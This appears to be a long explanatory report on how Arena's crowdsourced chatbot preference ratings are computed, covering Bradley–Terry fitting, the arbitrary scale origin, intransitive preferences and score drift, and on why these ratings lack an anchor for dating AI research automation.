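# Why crowdsourced preference ratings lack an anchor for forecasting AI research automation

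## How Arena ratings work and what a dated forecast needs from them

Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two AI chatbots, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the answer they prefer. The company behind the site uses these votes to compute a single Arena score for each model and ranks the models by it. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley and several other universities, and was later called LMArena. Its scores look like chess's Elo ratings, and many people call them "Elo" too.

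The top score on the leaderboard has risen for years. Some forecasters have extrapolated this trend to predict what AI models will be able to do and when, up to research automation, in which AI systems do AI research with little or no human labour. A score must meet more requirements to support such a forecast than to rank models.

### From a prompt to a score

Arena collects votes in battles, which start when a visitor types a prompt on any subject. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* post of December 2023 quotes a few real prompts, including a request for five suggestions on writing software with fewer bugs and another for a scene in which a lamia coils around an adventurer. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of whether Arena's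 voters have raised their standards, lists the four voting buttons as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

Most of these exchanges are short. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the platform's method, reports about 243,000 conversations up to January 2024, with an average of 1.3 turns each and 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt.

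The same paper explains why the site asks voters to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Voters in a large crowd don't share a grading scheme, so one may give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give five, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. A vote therefore records only a comparison, not whether either answer was correct or how a competent person would have done with the same prompt. The "both are bad" button comes closest to an absolute judgment, but a rating method that uses only who beat whom can count such a vote as a tie or discard it.

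Arena counts only blind votes in its rankings. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, or chat with a single one, but Arena excludes those votes, according to its *FAQ*. Since May 2026, however, it has counted votes from the tenth of single-model chats that it converts into blind battles partway through.

Arena then pools the votes and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. This statistical model, from 1952, gives each competitor a single score for strength, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two competitors' scores. The fitting program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two AI models and A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, the best-fitting gap is 100 points. With hundreds of AI models, no set of scores matches every pair exactly, so the program finds the best compromise.

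The fit also links models that were never compared directly. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 above C, then A is rated 200 above C, whether or not anyone compared A with C. Arena retires older models from battles, but a chain of opponents in between can still put a 2026 model on the same scale as one from 2023.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a model to be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena shows each score with a confidence interval and a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow.

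### What a gap in points means

A difference between two scores translates into an expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. The 10 and the 400 come from chess and only set the size of a point, so a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-scored model.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-scored model | Odds |
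|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, which Arena (2026) presents as an answer to the question of which model is best at "everyday chat", has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. Seven points come to an expected win rate of 51%, barely better than a coin toss. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model at 1,305, the leader should win about 78% of the time. (LMSYS's version of the fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so these percentages are strictly expected shares of the points.)

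The formula for expected win rate uses only the gap between two models' ratings. If Arena added 500 points to every model's rating, every expected win rate would stay the same, so Arena has to set the scale origin by convention, for example by giving one chosen model a fixed score.

### From a student project to a company

The first leaderboard, published on 3 May 2023, covered nine models and 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, a chat model that LMSYS itself had built on Meta's LLaMA, led with 1,169. In the launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) computed these scores with the online Elo method, which changes a model's rating after every game by K × (S − E). Here S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the expected result from the formula above, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. A model with an expected result of 0.64 gains 0.36K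 by winning and drops 0.64K by losing. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time.

Updating ratings after each battle made less sense for chatbots. LMSYS found that ratings computed this way varied a good deal, and for some months it steadied them by recomputing them across 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, it switched to the Bradley–Terry fit, which gave steadier scores and more accurate confidence intervals. LMSYS explained that it had the complete record of battles, so it didn't need to update ratings one battle at a time. It also reasoned that most of the models were fixed versions whose performance doesn't change between battles, so the order of the votes should not matter. However, it noted that a company hosting its own model can change it without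 telling anyone.

The organisation changed too. Chatbot Arena moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, as LMSYS announced in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the founders said they were forming a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). The company changed its name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026.

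Voting has grown since Arena's early days. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. By November 2026, the text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Arena now also runs separate leaderboards for images, video, web development and other uses. In June 2026, it reported more than 82 million votes across the whole platform and over 10 million users a month.

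### Quantity, trend and threshold

A forecast that names a date needs a quantity that can be measured repeatedly, a trend in that quantity, and a threshold value at which the milestone has been reached.

Suppose a town's river gauge reads 2.0 metres on Monday and the water is rising by 10 centimetres a day. To predict when the river will flood the market square, the town also needs to know the gauge reading at which water enters the square. If a survey puts that at 3.5 metres, the square will flood fifteen days after Monday, if the river keeps rising at the same rate.

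The zero mark on the staff is a scale origin. If the staff had been set a metre deeper, Monday's reading would have been 3.0 metres and the spill point 4.5, but the flood would still have been fifteen days off. The spill point is an anchor, a fact outside the readings that ties one of them to an event in the world. Without a survey to locate the spill point, a town with an excellent staff could measure exactly how fast its river is rising but could not date the flood, and recording the zero mark's position more carefully would not help.

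Arena scores supply the first two parts, and forecasters have good reasons to use them. One is that few measures of AI progress are as open. Arena releases a share of its votes, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced the release of the ranking code, so an outsider can refit the ranking model and check the calculations. A forecaster who distrusts a company's claims about its own model can also use votes that the company did not cast.

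Coverage is the next attraction. A trend needs many points over a long time, measured in the same way, and most tests of AI models cover a few years at best or leave out some of the main developers. Arena's text leaderboard runs from LLaMA 13B and the other models of the first weeks to the newest releases of late 2026. New models also arrive fast. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records Claude Fable 5.1 joining the text board on 2 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 11 September and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, in each case within days of release. (The changelog also records changes to the method of scoring, which complicate any comparison across years.)

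Arena ratings also have no maximum. A test marked out of 100 stops being informative once the best models score in the high nineties, and a forecaster who has fitted a line to its scores has to find another test. On Arena, a new model that beats the old leader 64% of the time is rated about 100 points higher, however good the old leader was. Because visitors keep bringing new prompts, a developer cannot collect them in advance, as it might with the questions on a fixed test.

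The resulting series can look very regular, which makes it tempting to extrapolate. Tunguz, a venture investor who follows the ratings on his blog, described the progress of all but the largest models as "linear in Elo-terms". The scores also matter outside research. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, judged that people were by then using them to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a long critique of how Arena works by researchers at Cohere Labs and several universities, calls it "a critical platform" for live evaluation.

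The threshold is harder to set. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the top score rises by 50 points a year from 1,527. It would reach 1,700 in about three and a half years and 2,000 in about nine and a half. The votes provide no basis for preferring either score as the threshold for research automation, and the choice changes the forecast by six years.

Some milestones avoid this problem because the ratings define them. For example, a forecaster could ask when a model will beat the present leader in ten battles out of eleven. Under the rating formula, that requires a rating 400 points above the leader's, or 1,927, and the trend is enough to give a date as long as the scale doesn't change. Research automation is different because forecasters define it in various ways that all refer to work that gets done, and winning any number of battles against other chatbots does not in itself meet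 those definitions.

The anchor therefore has to come from outside the ratings. It could be a human researcher who answers the same prompts and is scored by the same voters. It could also be a reliable relation between Arena scores and success at real research tasks, which would make rating a human unnecessary. It is an open question whether either anchor could turn a score for everyday chat into evidence that AI systems now do AI research on their own.

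## What the mathematics of the ratings leaves undetermined

An anchor for research automation has to come from outside the ratings, because adding the same constant to every score fits the votes equally well. Less obviously, when real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two AI models' scores depends on which other models are in the rating pool.

### Adding a constant to every score

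To fit scores to votes, a program needs a measure of how well a given set of scores accounts for what voters chose. The usual measure is the likelihood, the probability that the statistical model assigns to the exact record of votes. Leaving ties aside, each battle i contributes one factor, which is the expected win rate of whichever AI model in fact won:

P_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_loser − R_winner)/400))

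The likelihood L is the product of these factors over all N battles:

L = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_N

The program looks for the scores that make L as large as possible. If A beat B twice and lost once, L is largest when A's expected win rate is two thirds, which corresponds to a gap of about 120 points. L is then 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148. Scores of 1,120 for A and 1,000 for B give that value, as do 120 and 0, or 5,120 and 5,000.

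The same thing happens with any record of votes. If we add a constant c to every score, the difference inside each factor becomes

(R_loser + c) − (R_winner + c) = R_loser − R_winner

so no P_i changes, and neither does L. If one set of scores maximises the likelihood, every shifted copy of it does too. N plays no part in the argument, so nine million votes leave c exactly as free as three votes do.

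LMSYS (2024) describes fitting the scores with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The program multiplies each entry by that model's score and adds up the results. A constant added to every score cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once.

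The votes don't contain a zero point for the ratings, so a better formula could not recover one. If every model on Arena improved overnight by amounts that left voters' choices between them unchanged, the new votes would look just like the old ones. Some visitors might press "both are bad" less often, but a copy of LMSYS's ranking script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, counts that vote as an ordinary tie.

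### Where Arena sets the zero

A leaderboard has to print some numbers, so its makers need a rule for choosing among the shifted copies.

One option is to penalise large scores. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil do this in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, partly to make the solution unique. All the shifted copies predict the votes equally well, so the penalty alone determines which one the fit returns. A penalty based on the squares of the scores gives the copy whose average is zero. The three then multiply the scores by 400 and add 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step they call "purely cosmetic". Others choose different baselines, such as the average of 2,000 that Ascent Stats uses as an example in *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings*, on competition climbing.

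Another option is to fix one model's score and shift the others to match. The script on Hugging Face, which comes from LMSYS's FastChat code, adds 1,000 and then shifts every score so that LLaMA-13B, one of the first models on the site, has exactly 800. LMSYS used FastChat's script for its public scores. A user, eduagarcia, compared the script's scores with the public ones in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, and a maintainer replied that the board published on 29 March 2024 used the same data and settings as the script. The remaining differences, all under half a point, came from the precision of the calculation.

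Forum commenters often say that the scale is instead set by fixing Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023, at 1114. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* confirms this figure for the summer of 2025. Its graphs show Mixtral at 1114.0 in every recalculation, and it explains that scores are "invariant to shifts". A model fixed this way is easy to spot on a leaderboard because its margin of error is zero.

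LMArena fixes Mixtral's rating at 1114 and calls this "anchoring". In this report's terms, the procedure only sets the scale's origin, because it doesn't tie 1114 to anything that Mixtral or any other model can do.

LMArena has since replaced FastChat with Arena-Rank, which it described at release as the code behind all its leaderboards. The example published with the package does not specify a model to hold fixed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in it with 1,124. If Mixtral stood at 1,114 on the same scale, the best model in a dataset from mid-2025 would lead a model from 2023 by only ten points, an expected win rate of 51%. That is hard to believe, so the example almost certainly uses a different zero point. A forecaster who added its 1,124 to a chart of leaderboard scores would show a sharp drop that never happened.

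The figure of 1114 is a documented convention of 2025, and it may or may not still hold for the scores of November 2026. The Arena changelog records no change of origin between late April and late October. On 18 November, Arena announced a methodology update, mainly for its separate leaderboard of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out longer tasks), but the notice gives no origin for the text scores. A change of origin would not affect expected win rates, but it would look like a sudden jump in ability if scores from different years were joined into one series.

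### What a scale without a natural zero allows

Statisticians call this kind of scale an interval scale. Calendar years are an example. The time from 1990 to 2010 is twice the time from 2010 to 2020, but the ratio of the year 2000 to the year 1000 has no meaning, because a calendar with a different starting point would change it.

As long as the Bradley–Terry model fits, one can compare or average the gaps between Arena scores, or work out how many points a year the top score has gained. These calculations all use differences between scores, so the arbitrary constant added to every score cancels out.

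Percentage differences between ratings are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On the November 2026 leaderboard, the leader's 1,527 is 17% higher than Granite 4.1 8B's 1,305. Adding 500 to both scores reduces the difference to 12% but leaves the leader's expected win rate at 78%. A doubling time for the top score is meaningless for the same reason.

Converting each score R into a strength of 10^(R/400) gives a meaningful ratio. Adding a constant to all the scores multiplies all the strengths by the same factor, so the ratio between any two strengths stays the same. A lead of about 120 points then means "twice as strong", but only in the sense that the stronger model wins two battles for each one it loses. It need not finish twice as much work, or do the same work in half the time.

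Equal rating gaps imply only equal win rates. A rise from 1,100 to 1,200 and a rise from 1,400 to 1,500 both imply that the newer model wins 64% of battles against the older one, but the two rises may reflect different gains in programming skill or save researchers different amounts of time. Tunguz found progress "linear in Elo-terms", meaning that the logarithm of the odds of winning a vote rose linearly. Progress in research ability could be speeding up or slowing down while that trend stays linear.

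The free constant also complicates comparisons between subjects. Arena computes separate scores for categories such as coding and creative writing, and each fit needs its own origin. A model with 1,450 in coding and 1,400 in creative writing doesn't necessarily code better than it writes. If Mixtral has 1,114 in both categories, the model's lead over Mixtral is 50 points larger in coding, but that could be because Mixtral was a poor programmer. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, count the lack of meaningful comparison across tasks among the main limitations of current rating systems, and they designed their own system partly to fix it.

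### Whether a strong newcomer takes points from older models

People sometimes explain a model's falling leaderboard score by saying that a strong new model has taken points from the others. The online Elo method works this way, because the winner of each battle gains the same number of points that the loser drops. In the FastChat version, every model starts at 1,000 and K is 4. If a model rated 1,070 loses to a newcomer still at 1,000, it drops 2.4 points and the newcomer gains 2.4.

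Arena gave up that method in December 2023, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the whole record has no such transfer. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, a gap of 70 points. Then a much stronger model, D, arrives. It beats A 90% of the time and B 93% of the time, just as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a model 382 points above A. The effect on the printed scores depends on the rule for the origin:

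| Rule for the origin | A | B | D | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fixed at 1,000, before D arrives | 1,070 | 1,000 | – | 70 |
| B fixed at 1,000, after D arrives | 1,070 | 1,000 | 1,452 | 70 |
| Average fixed at 1,000, before D arrives | 1,035 | 965 | – | 70 |
| Average fixed at 1,000, after D arrives | 896 | 826 | 1,278 | 70 |

With B's score fixed, neither old model loses anything. With the average fixed, A and B each drop 139 points, which looks dramatic but is only a change of origin: A still leads B by 70. (With real votes, the gap would also wobble a little by chance, and less so as votes accumulate.)

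The rule used to set the level of the ratings strongly affects how the top score changes over time. If a leaderboard keeps the average of its pool at 1,000 and the whole field improves together, the leader's score can stay level for years. If it instead fixes the score of one old model, the top score can rise. A rising line on Arena therefore reflects progress relative to that old model, and its slope is only as reliable as the rating gaps that connect the old model to the new ones.

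### Three models that don't fit on one line

Those gaps stay put when newcomers arrive only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters correctly. A small example shows what happens otherwise.

Suppose that A beats B in 60 of 100 battles. Fitted alone, the two models have a gap of

400 × log10(60/40) = 400 × 0.1761 = 70.4 points

When C joins, it loses to B in 60 of 100 battles and splits 100 battles evenly with A. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all three results. If A has odds of 1.5 to 1 against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A should have odds of 2.25 to 1 against C and win about 69 of their 100 battles, but it won 50.

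The program has to settle for the best compromise. At the maximum of the likelihood, each model's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won, which is a general property of this kind of regression. A won 60 + 50 = 110 battles, B won 40 + 60 = 100, and C won 40 + 50 = 90. B won exactly half its battles, and A is as far above half as C is below, so B lies midway between them. Call the distance d, so that A leads B by d and C by 2d. Dividing A's 110 wins by the 100 battles in each pair gives

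1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) + 1/(1 + 10^(−2d/400)) = 1.10

Trying d = 23.3 gives 0.533 + 0.567 = 1.10, so A now leads B by about 23 points.

| Pair | Actual win rate of the first model | Win rate expected from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53% |
| B against C | 60% | 53% |
| A against C | 50% | 57% |

A's lead has shrunk by two thirds, although neither A nor B has changed and A still wins 60% of their battles. Choosing another origin doesn't restore the lead. If B is fixed at 1,000, A falls from 1,070 to 1,023, and if A is fixed at 1,070, B rises from 1,000 to 1,047.

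The result also depends on how many votes each pair receives. If A and B had been compared ten times as often as the other pairs, with the same percentages, A's lead would be about 64 points. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores, and Arena's policy on this has varied. Chiang and colleagues designed a method that picked pairs to settle the ranking with fewer votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models now typically have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments, and the fit reweights the votes so that the scores "remain unbiased" however often each pair is compared.

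Reweighting prevents the matching policy from distorting the scores by accident, but it can't make three inconsistent results consistent. Someone still has to decide how much each pair should count, and when no set of scores fits every pair, different weights produce different gaps between the scores.

### Comparing models that never met

Arena may retire a model from battle because a newer version in its series has come out or because cheaper and better models are available. Many of the rating gaps that matter to a forecaster are therefore estimated indirectly, through chains of battles with other models.

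A path of battles has to link the models of 2023 to those of 2026. Otherwise, the proof about the constant would apply to each group separately, so one could add 300 points to only the newer models without changing the prediction for any recorded battle. The gap between the groups would then be arbitrary. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which sets out the mathematics of these ratings, treats a connected network of comparisons as a requirement for this reason.

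Suppose six models are released one after another, each beats the one before it in 64% of battles, and no one has voted on the newest against the oldest. Each step is worth 100 points, so the newest leads the oldest by 500 and should beat it 95% of the time. That prediction depends on the assumptions that gaps add up along the chain and that each model in the middle faced similar voters and prompts against its predecessor and its successor.

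Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the five steps has an independent chance error of about 5 points, the error over the whole chain is about 11 points. If every step is 5 points too large for some common reason, the whole chain is 25 points too large, and collecting more votes will not reduce that error.

One common reason could be that voters want different things. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a single Bradley–Terry ranking is incompatible with varied preferences and can systematically misrepresent users who favour fundamentally different behaviour. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, which has long dealt with a puzzle that applies here. Imagine three equal groups of voters:

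- The programmers prefer A to B and B to C.
- The novelists prefer B to C and C to A.
- The students prefer C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of all voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is called intransitivity. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score and so predicts an even split in every pair, when each pair actually splits two to one.

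Adding up the rating gaps from A to B and from B to C can give a different result from comparing A and C directly, even when preferences aren't circular. Suppose that half of the voters ask hard questions, and their votes put A 400 points above B and B 400 points above C. The other half ask easy questions, find all three answers equally good and choose at random. The Bradley–Terry model holds perfectly within each half. Across all voters, A beats B in 70% of battles and B beats C in 70%, which is a gap of 151 points each time. Adding these gaps puts A 302 points above C, with an expected win rate of 85%. But when A and C meet, A wins only 75% of the time, because it wins nearly every vote from the first half but still only half the votes from the second. The direct gap is 186 points.

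The order of the models in this example is correct, which is enough for a user who only wants to choose one. But the chain overstates the total distance by more than half, which is a serious error for a forecaster. The three models and the two kinds of voter are invented, so the example doesn't measure the error in Arena's actual scores. Direct battles between old and new models would measure it, but they are rare because old models are retired.

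### Ties, covariates and several components

Some extensions of the Bradley–Terry model deal with the faults just described, but none of the extensions gives the ratings a zero point.

Ties are the simplest case. Because the FastChat script splits a tie evenly, two models that always tie and two that trade wins evenly both get a rating gap of zero, though voters may see the first pair as interchangeable and have strong opinions about the second. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* considers statistical models that give ties their own probability. That probability still depends on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

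Other extensions add covariates, which are measured features of a battle that might affect the vote, such as the length of the answers. In May 2026, Arena added two of them after it began counting single-model chats that it had converted into battles. It had found that voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. With covariates, the quantity that the program fits has the form

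log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + (effect of the feature × its value in this battle)

Here the program estimates the effect of each feature along with the scores. The gap between A and B then represents how they would fare in a battle where these features gave neither an advantage. This can remove a bias that Arena has identified and measured. But the scores also depend on which influences Arena chooses to correct for, and adding a covariate can change the gaps between models even when the models themselves have not changed.

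Angelopoulos and colleagues also let each competitor consist of several parts. An AI agent might combine a language model with a search tool, and the fit gives each part its own score. The scores then have more than one free constant. If every competitor has one model and one tool, adding a constant to all the model scores and a different constant to all the tool scores doesn't change any prediction.

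The leaderboard for agents that Arena opened in June 2026 records signals such as whether users mark a task as a success, instead of comparing two answers. A success rate has a natural zero, because an agent can complete none of its tasks. However, the leaderboard reports each model's effect relative to a baseline, typically an equal mix of the models on offer. A score of zero then means that a model is as good as the average of the current pool, and that average changes as new models join.

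### The comparison with temperature

A defender of the ratings can accept all of this about the zero and still argue that it doesn't matter, because temperature scales also have a zero set by convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places, yet a cook with either thermometer can predict when a pot of water will boil, provided the cook knows that water boils at 100 °C or 212 °F. Someone had to find that out by boiling water with a thermometer in it, and after that the choice of zero did no harm.

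This is correct, so the arbitrary zero does not by itself prevent the scores from supporting a forecast. If someone established that AI systems can automate research once they reach a certain score, a forecaster could use that score whichever model Arena holds fixed, just as the town with the river gauge could use its spill point wherever the zero mark stood.

Wherever a temperature scale sets its zero, however, any sound thermometer using that scale gives the same reading for boiling water at a given air pressure, no matter what other liquids people have measured. Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres, and a cook who knows the altitude can correct for this. An Arena threshold would need similar stability, with the same score corresponding to the same ability in later years, after the models, voters and prompts have changed.

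The three-model example shows how a human anchor could fail. Suppose B is a human researcher whose answers enter the battles, with a score fixed at 1,000, and the agreed milestone is a lead of 70 points over B. Model A wins 60% of its battles against B, so it meets the milestone. When C joins the pool, A's score falls to 1,023 and it no longer qualifies, although its record against B has not changed.

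## What the leaderboard's own record shows about drift

A's fall in the three-model example is a case of drift. Drift is a change in a model's score, or in the gap between two models' scores, when the models haven't changed. Arena has published enough of its history to show how much drift occurs on the real leaderboard.

The changelog lists dated changes from 14 July 2025 onwards. On 2 April 2026, Arena (2026) released every leaderboard it had published since May 2023 as a public dataset. Arena reports that the average score of the top five text models rose over that time from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500, which is somewhat more than 150 points a year. The dataset keeps the scores as first published, so the rise reflects both better models and changes in the scale.

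### New, retired and renamed models

On 5 December 2025, Arena's text leaderboard covered 280 models and 4.7 million votes. Less than a year later, it had 427 models and nearly twice as many votes. Arena added 13 models in September 2026.

Model removals are harder to trace, because the changelog links to GitHub for most of them. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lets developers preview a model but removes it if the public still can't use it two weeks after its score appears (Arena, 2026). Votes on retired models stay in the fit. In August 2025, Arena explained that battles against hidden models still help estimate the strength of visible ones, and it began including those battles in the vote totals.

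The model behind a leaderboard name sometimes changes. In March 2026, Arena gave an older version of xAI's image generator a dated name because the plain name now belonged to a newer version. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards (not the text board) using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason. A change of model can easily be mistaken for drift on a chart. Dated versions such as GPT-4-0314, OpenAI's GPT-4 as of 14 March 2023, are safer to follow.

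### Different votes and prompts

On 14 July 2025, Arena tightened its handling of repeated prompts. Its software counts how often each distinct prompt appears and caps the number of votes kept on each of the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all submitted votes. Arena also strengthened a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, such as by asking its name. The filter flags fewer than 4% of votes.

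On 17 September 2025, Arena began removing the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whose choices seemed arbitrary. Arbitrary votes shrink the gaps between models. Suppose that one model truly wins 76% of battles against another, a gap of 200 points, but that a tenth of all votes are coin tosses. The recorded win rate is then about 73%, which gives a gap of only 176 points. Removing the coin tosses would add 24 points to the gap. (The 10% is invented, as Arena doesn't report how many votes this filter removes.)

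Arena rebuilt its whole data pipeline in January 2026 to apply its filters more consistently. It reported minimal changes in the rankings but warned that scores based on few votes might change more.

The change of 12 May 2026 altered what voters ask as well as which votes count. The single-model chats that Arena converts into battles include earlier conversation and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and detailed instructions. Arena also said it would gradually add such votes cast from March to May, so months-old votes could shift a model's score.

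Changes in the mix of prompts over the years are hard to measure because a language model assigns the categories. When the shares of categories shifted in its 2025 data, Arena (2025) traced most of the shift to its own replacement of a Llama labelling model with one by DeepSeek. The newer model applied the "instruction following" label much more selectively. A chart of prompt types over time can therefore show a shift even when users' habits haven't changed.

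### Changes to the formula

On 23 July 2025, Arena improved its scheme for weighting battles. Each battle now counts in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear. New weights can change the gaps between models' scores even when the votes are the same. The confidence intervals also widened, which produced more ties in the rankings.

Counting a tied vote as half a win for each model also pulls the win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the rating gap between the models. If a model wins 50 battles, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 60% and its lead is 70 rating points. Without the ties, its win rate is 62.5% and its lead is 89 points.

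Arena's autumn 2026 boards show how leaving out ties changes scores based on real votes. With ties included, the leader scores 1,526 and the sixth-placed model 1,503. Without ties, they score 1,550 and 1,522, so the top score rises by 24 points and the gap between the two grows from 23 points to 28. Voters had called about a quarter of the sixth-placed model's battles a tie. The converted chats that Arena has counted since May 2026 contribute no ties, so a growing share of them could also widen the gaps between scores. The two bias terms introduced with these chats don't correct for the missing ties.

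The latest addition is AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July 2026, according to Arena (2026). It gives a new model a score before people have voted on it. A reward model, which is a program trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer a person would prefer, takes the voters' place. Arena describes the procedure:

1. It samples real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
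3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on other models and fits the scores as usual.

Arena tested AutoEval by training the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart and in all pairs more than 15 points apart.

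The board labels these scores "AutoEval" and replaces them once enough people have voted, so they should have little effect on a long trend. But a forecaster who records each model's score on the day of release will collect scores based on human votes before August 2026 and machine predictions of votes from then on. In its account of the reward model, Arena also acknowledges that human preferences are "a moving target" because users' expectations change, so training has to adapt to recent votes.

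### The same models at different dates

The changelog gives few figures for how far these changes moved the scores, but old copies of the leaderboard show the movement. The scores below come from those copies, not from Arena's historical dataset, so they cover only a few dates. A user's copy on Hugging Face preserves the board of 21 March 2025. The copy of 5 December 2025 lacks model names, but each model's developer, licence and vote count identify it with reasonable confidence.

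| Model | 21 March 2025 | 5 December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 1,186 | 1,286 | +100 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,247 | 1,322 | +75 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,285 | 1,345 | +60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1,398 | 1,443 | +45 |
| Highest score on the board | 1,404 | 1,491 | +87 |

All four models gained points without changing, and the three oldest did so while their vote totals fell by 2% to 4%. The oldest gained most, and the gaps between them narrowed, so more than the scale's origin must have moved, since a change in origin alone would have raised all four equally. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4-0314 shrank from 212 points to 157, which lowers its expected win rate from 77% to 71%. The gap between the top and bottom of the board also shrank, from 604 points to 539, although stronger models had joined at the top.

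Style control, Arena's correction for the effect of length and formatting on votes, probably accounts for much of this. The March scores don't include it. By August 2025 Arena treated its search board as an exception and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit there, which implies that style control was the default for text. In the March copy, applying the correction raises GPT-4-0314 from 84th to 64th and Claude 3 Opus from 54th to 37th. The new filters and the new weights arrived in the same months, and their effects can't be separated by comparing these two boards.

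The origin seems to have moved as well. LMArena had fixed Mixtral-8x7B's score at 1,114, but no Mistral model on the December board has that score, and no model has the zero margin of error that would mark a fixed one. The changelog has no entry for the change, so a reader who relied on it to find breaks in the series would miss this one.

The following year was much calmer. An undated Arena page from September 2026 or later gives scores for several older models that also appear on the December board:

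| Model | 5 December 2025 | September 2026 or later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B SimPO | 1,278 | 1,280 | +2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,274 | 1,274 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,318 | 1,317 | −1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,340 | 1,342 | +2 |

Between those dates, Arena rebuilt its pipeline, started counting converted chats, and added two bias terms and well over a hundred new models. The four scores changed by at most 2 points, and the gaps between them by at most 3. By contrast, two of these models, Gemma 2 9B SimPO and Mistral Small 24B, had gained 62 and 61 points between March and December 2025.

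The ratings are this stable partly because a model stops receiving votes once Arena retires it, so today's voters get no chance to judge it differently. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* of 17 October 2025 lists GPT-4.5 at 1,441 on 14,644 votes. Seven weeks later its rating was 1,443 on the same number of votes, so the 2-point rise must have come from changes elsewhere in the record.

Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February 2026, is a better test because people kept voting on it. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, an early copy of the board, lists two versions of the model with scores of 1,502 and 1,501, each based on 12,000 to 13,000 votes. Arena's board of 18 November 2026 gives the version called "High" a score of 1,503, based on about 84,000 votes. The score therefore changed by only one or two points, depending on which early version "High" corresponds to, after about seven times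 as many votes, many of them on harder prompts.

This is good evidence that the scale held steady in 2026, but none of these scores would have moved if voters had become harder to please and marked down every model equally.

### Private tests and silent retirements

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed outside study of the record, covers an earlier period, from January 2024 to April 2025. It examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from Arena's releases, and the researchers collected another 5,800 battles by crawling the site. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few battles.

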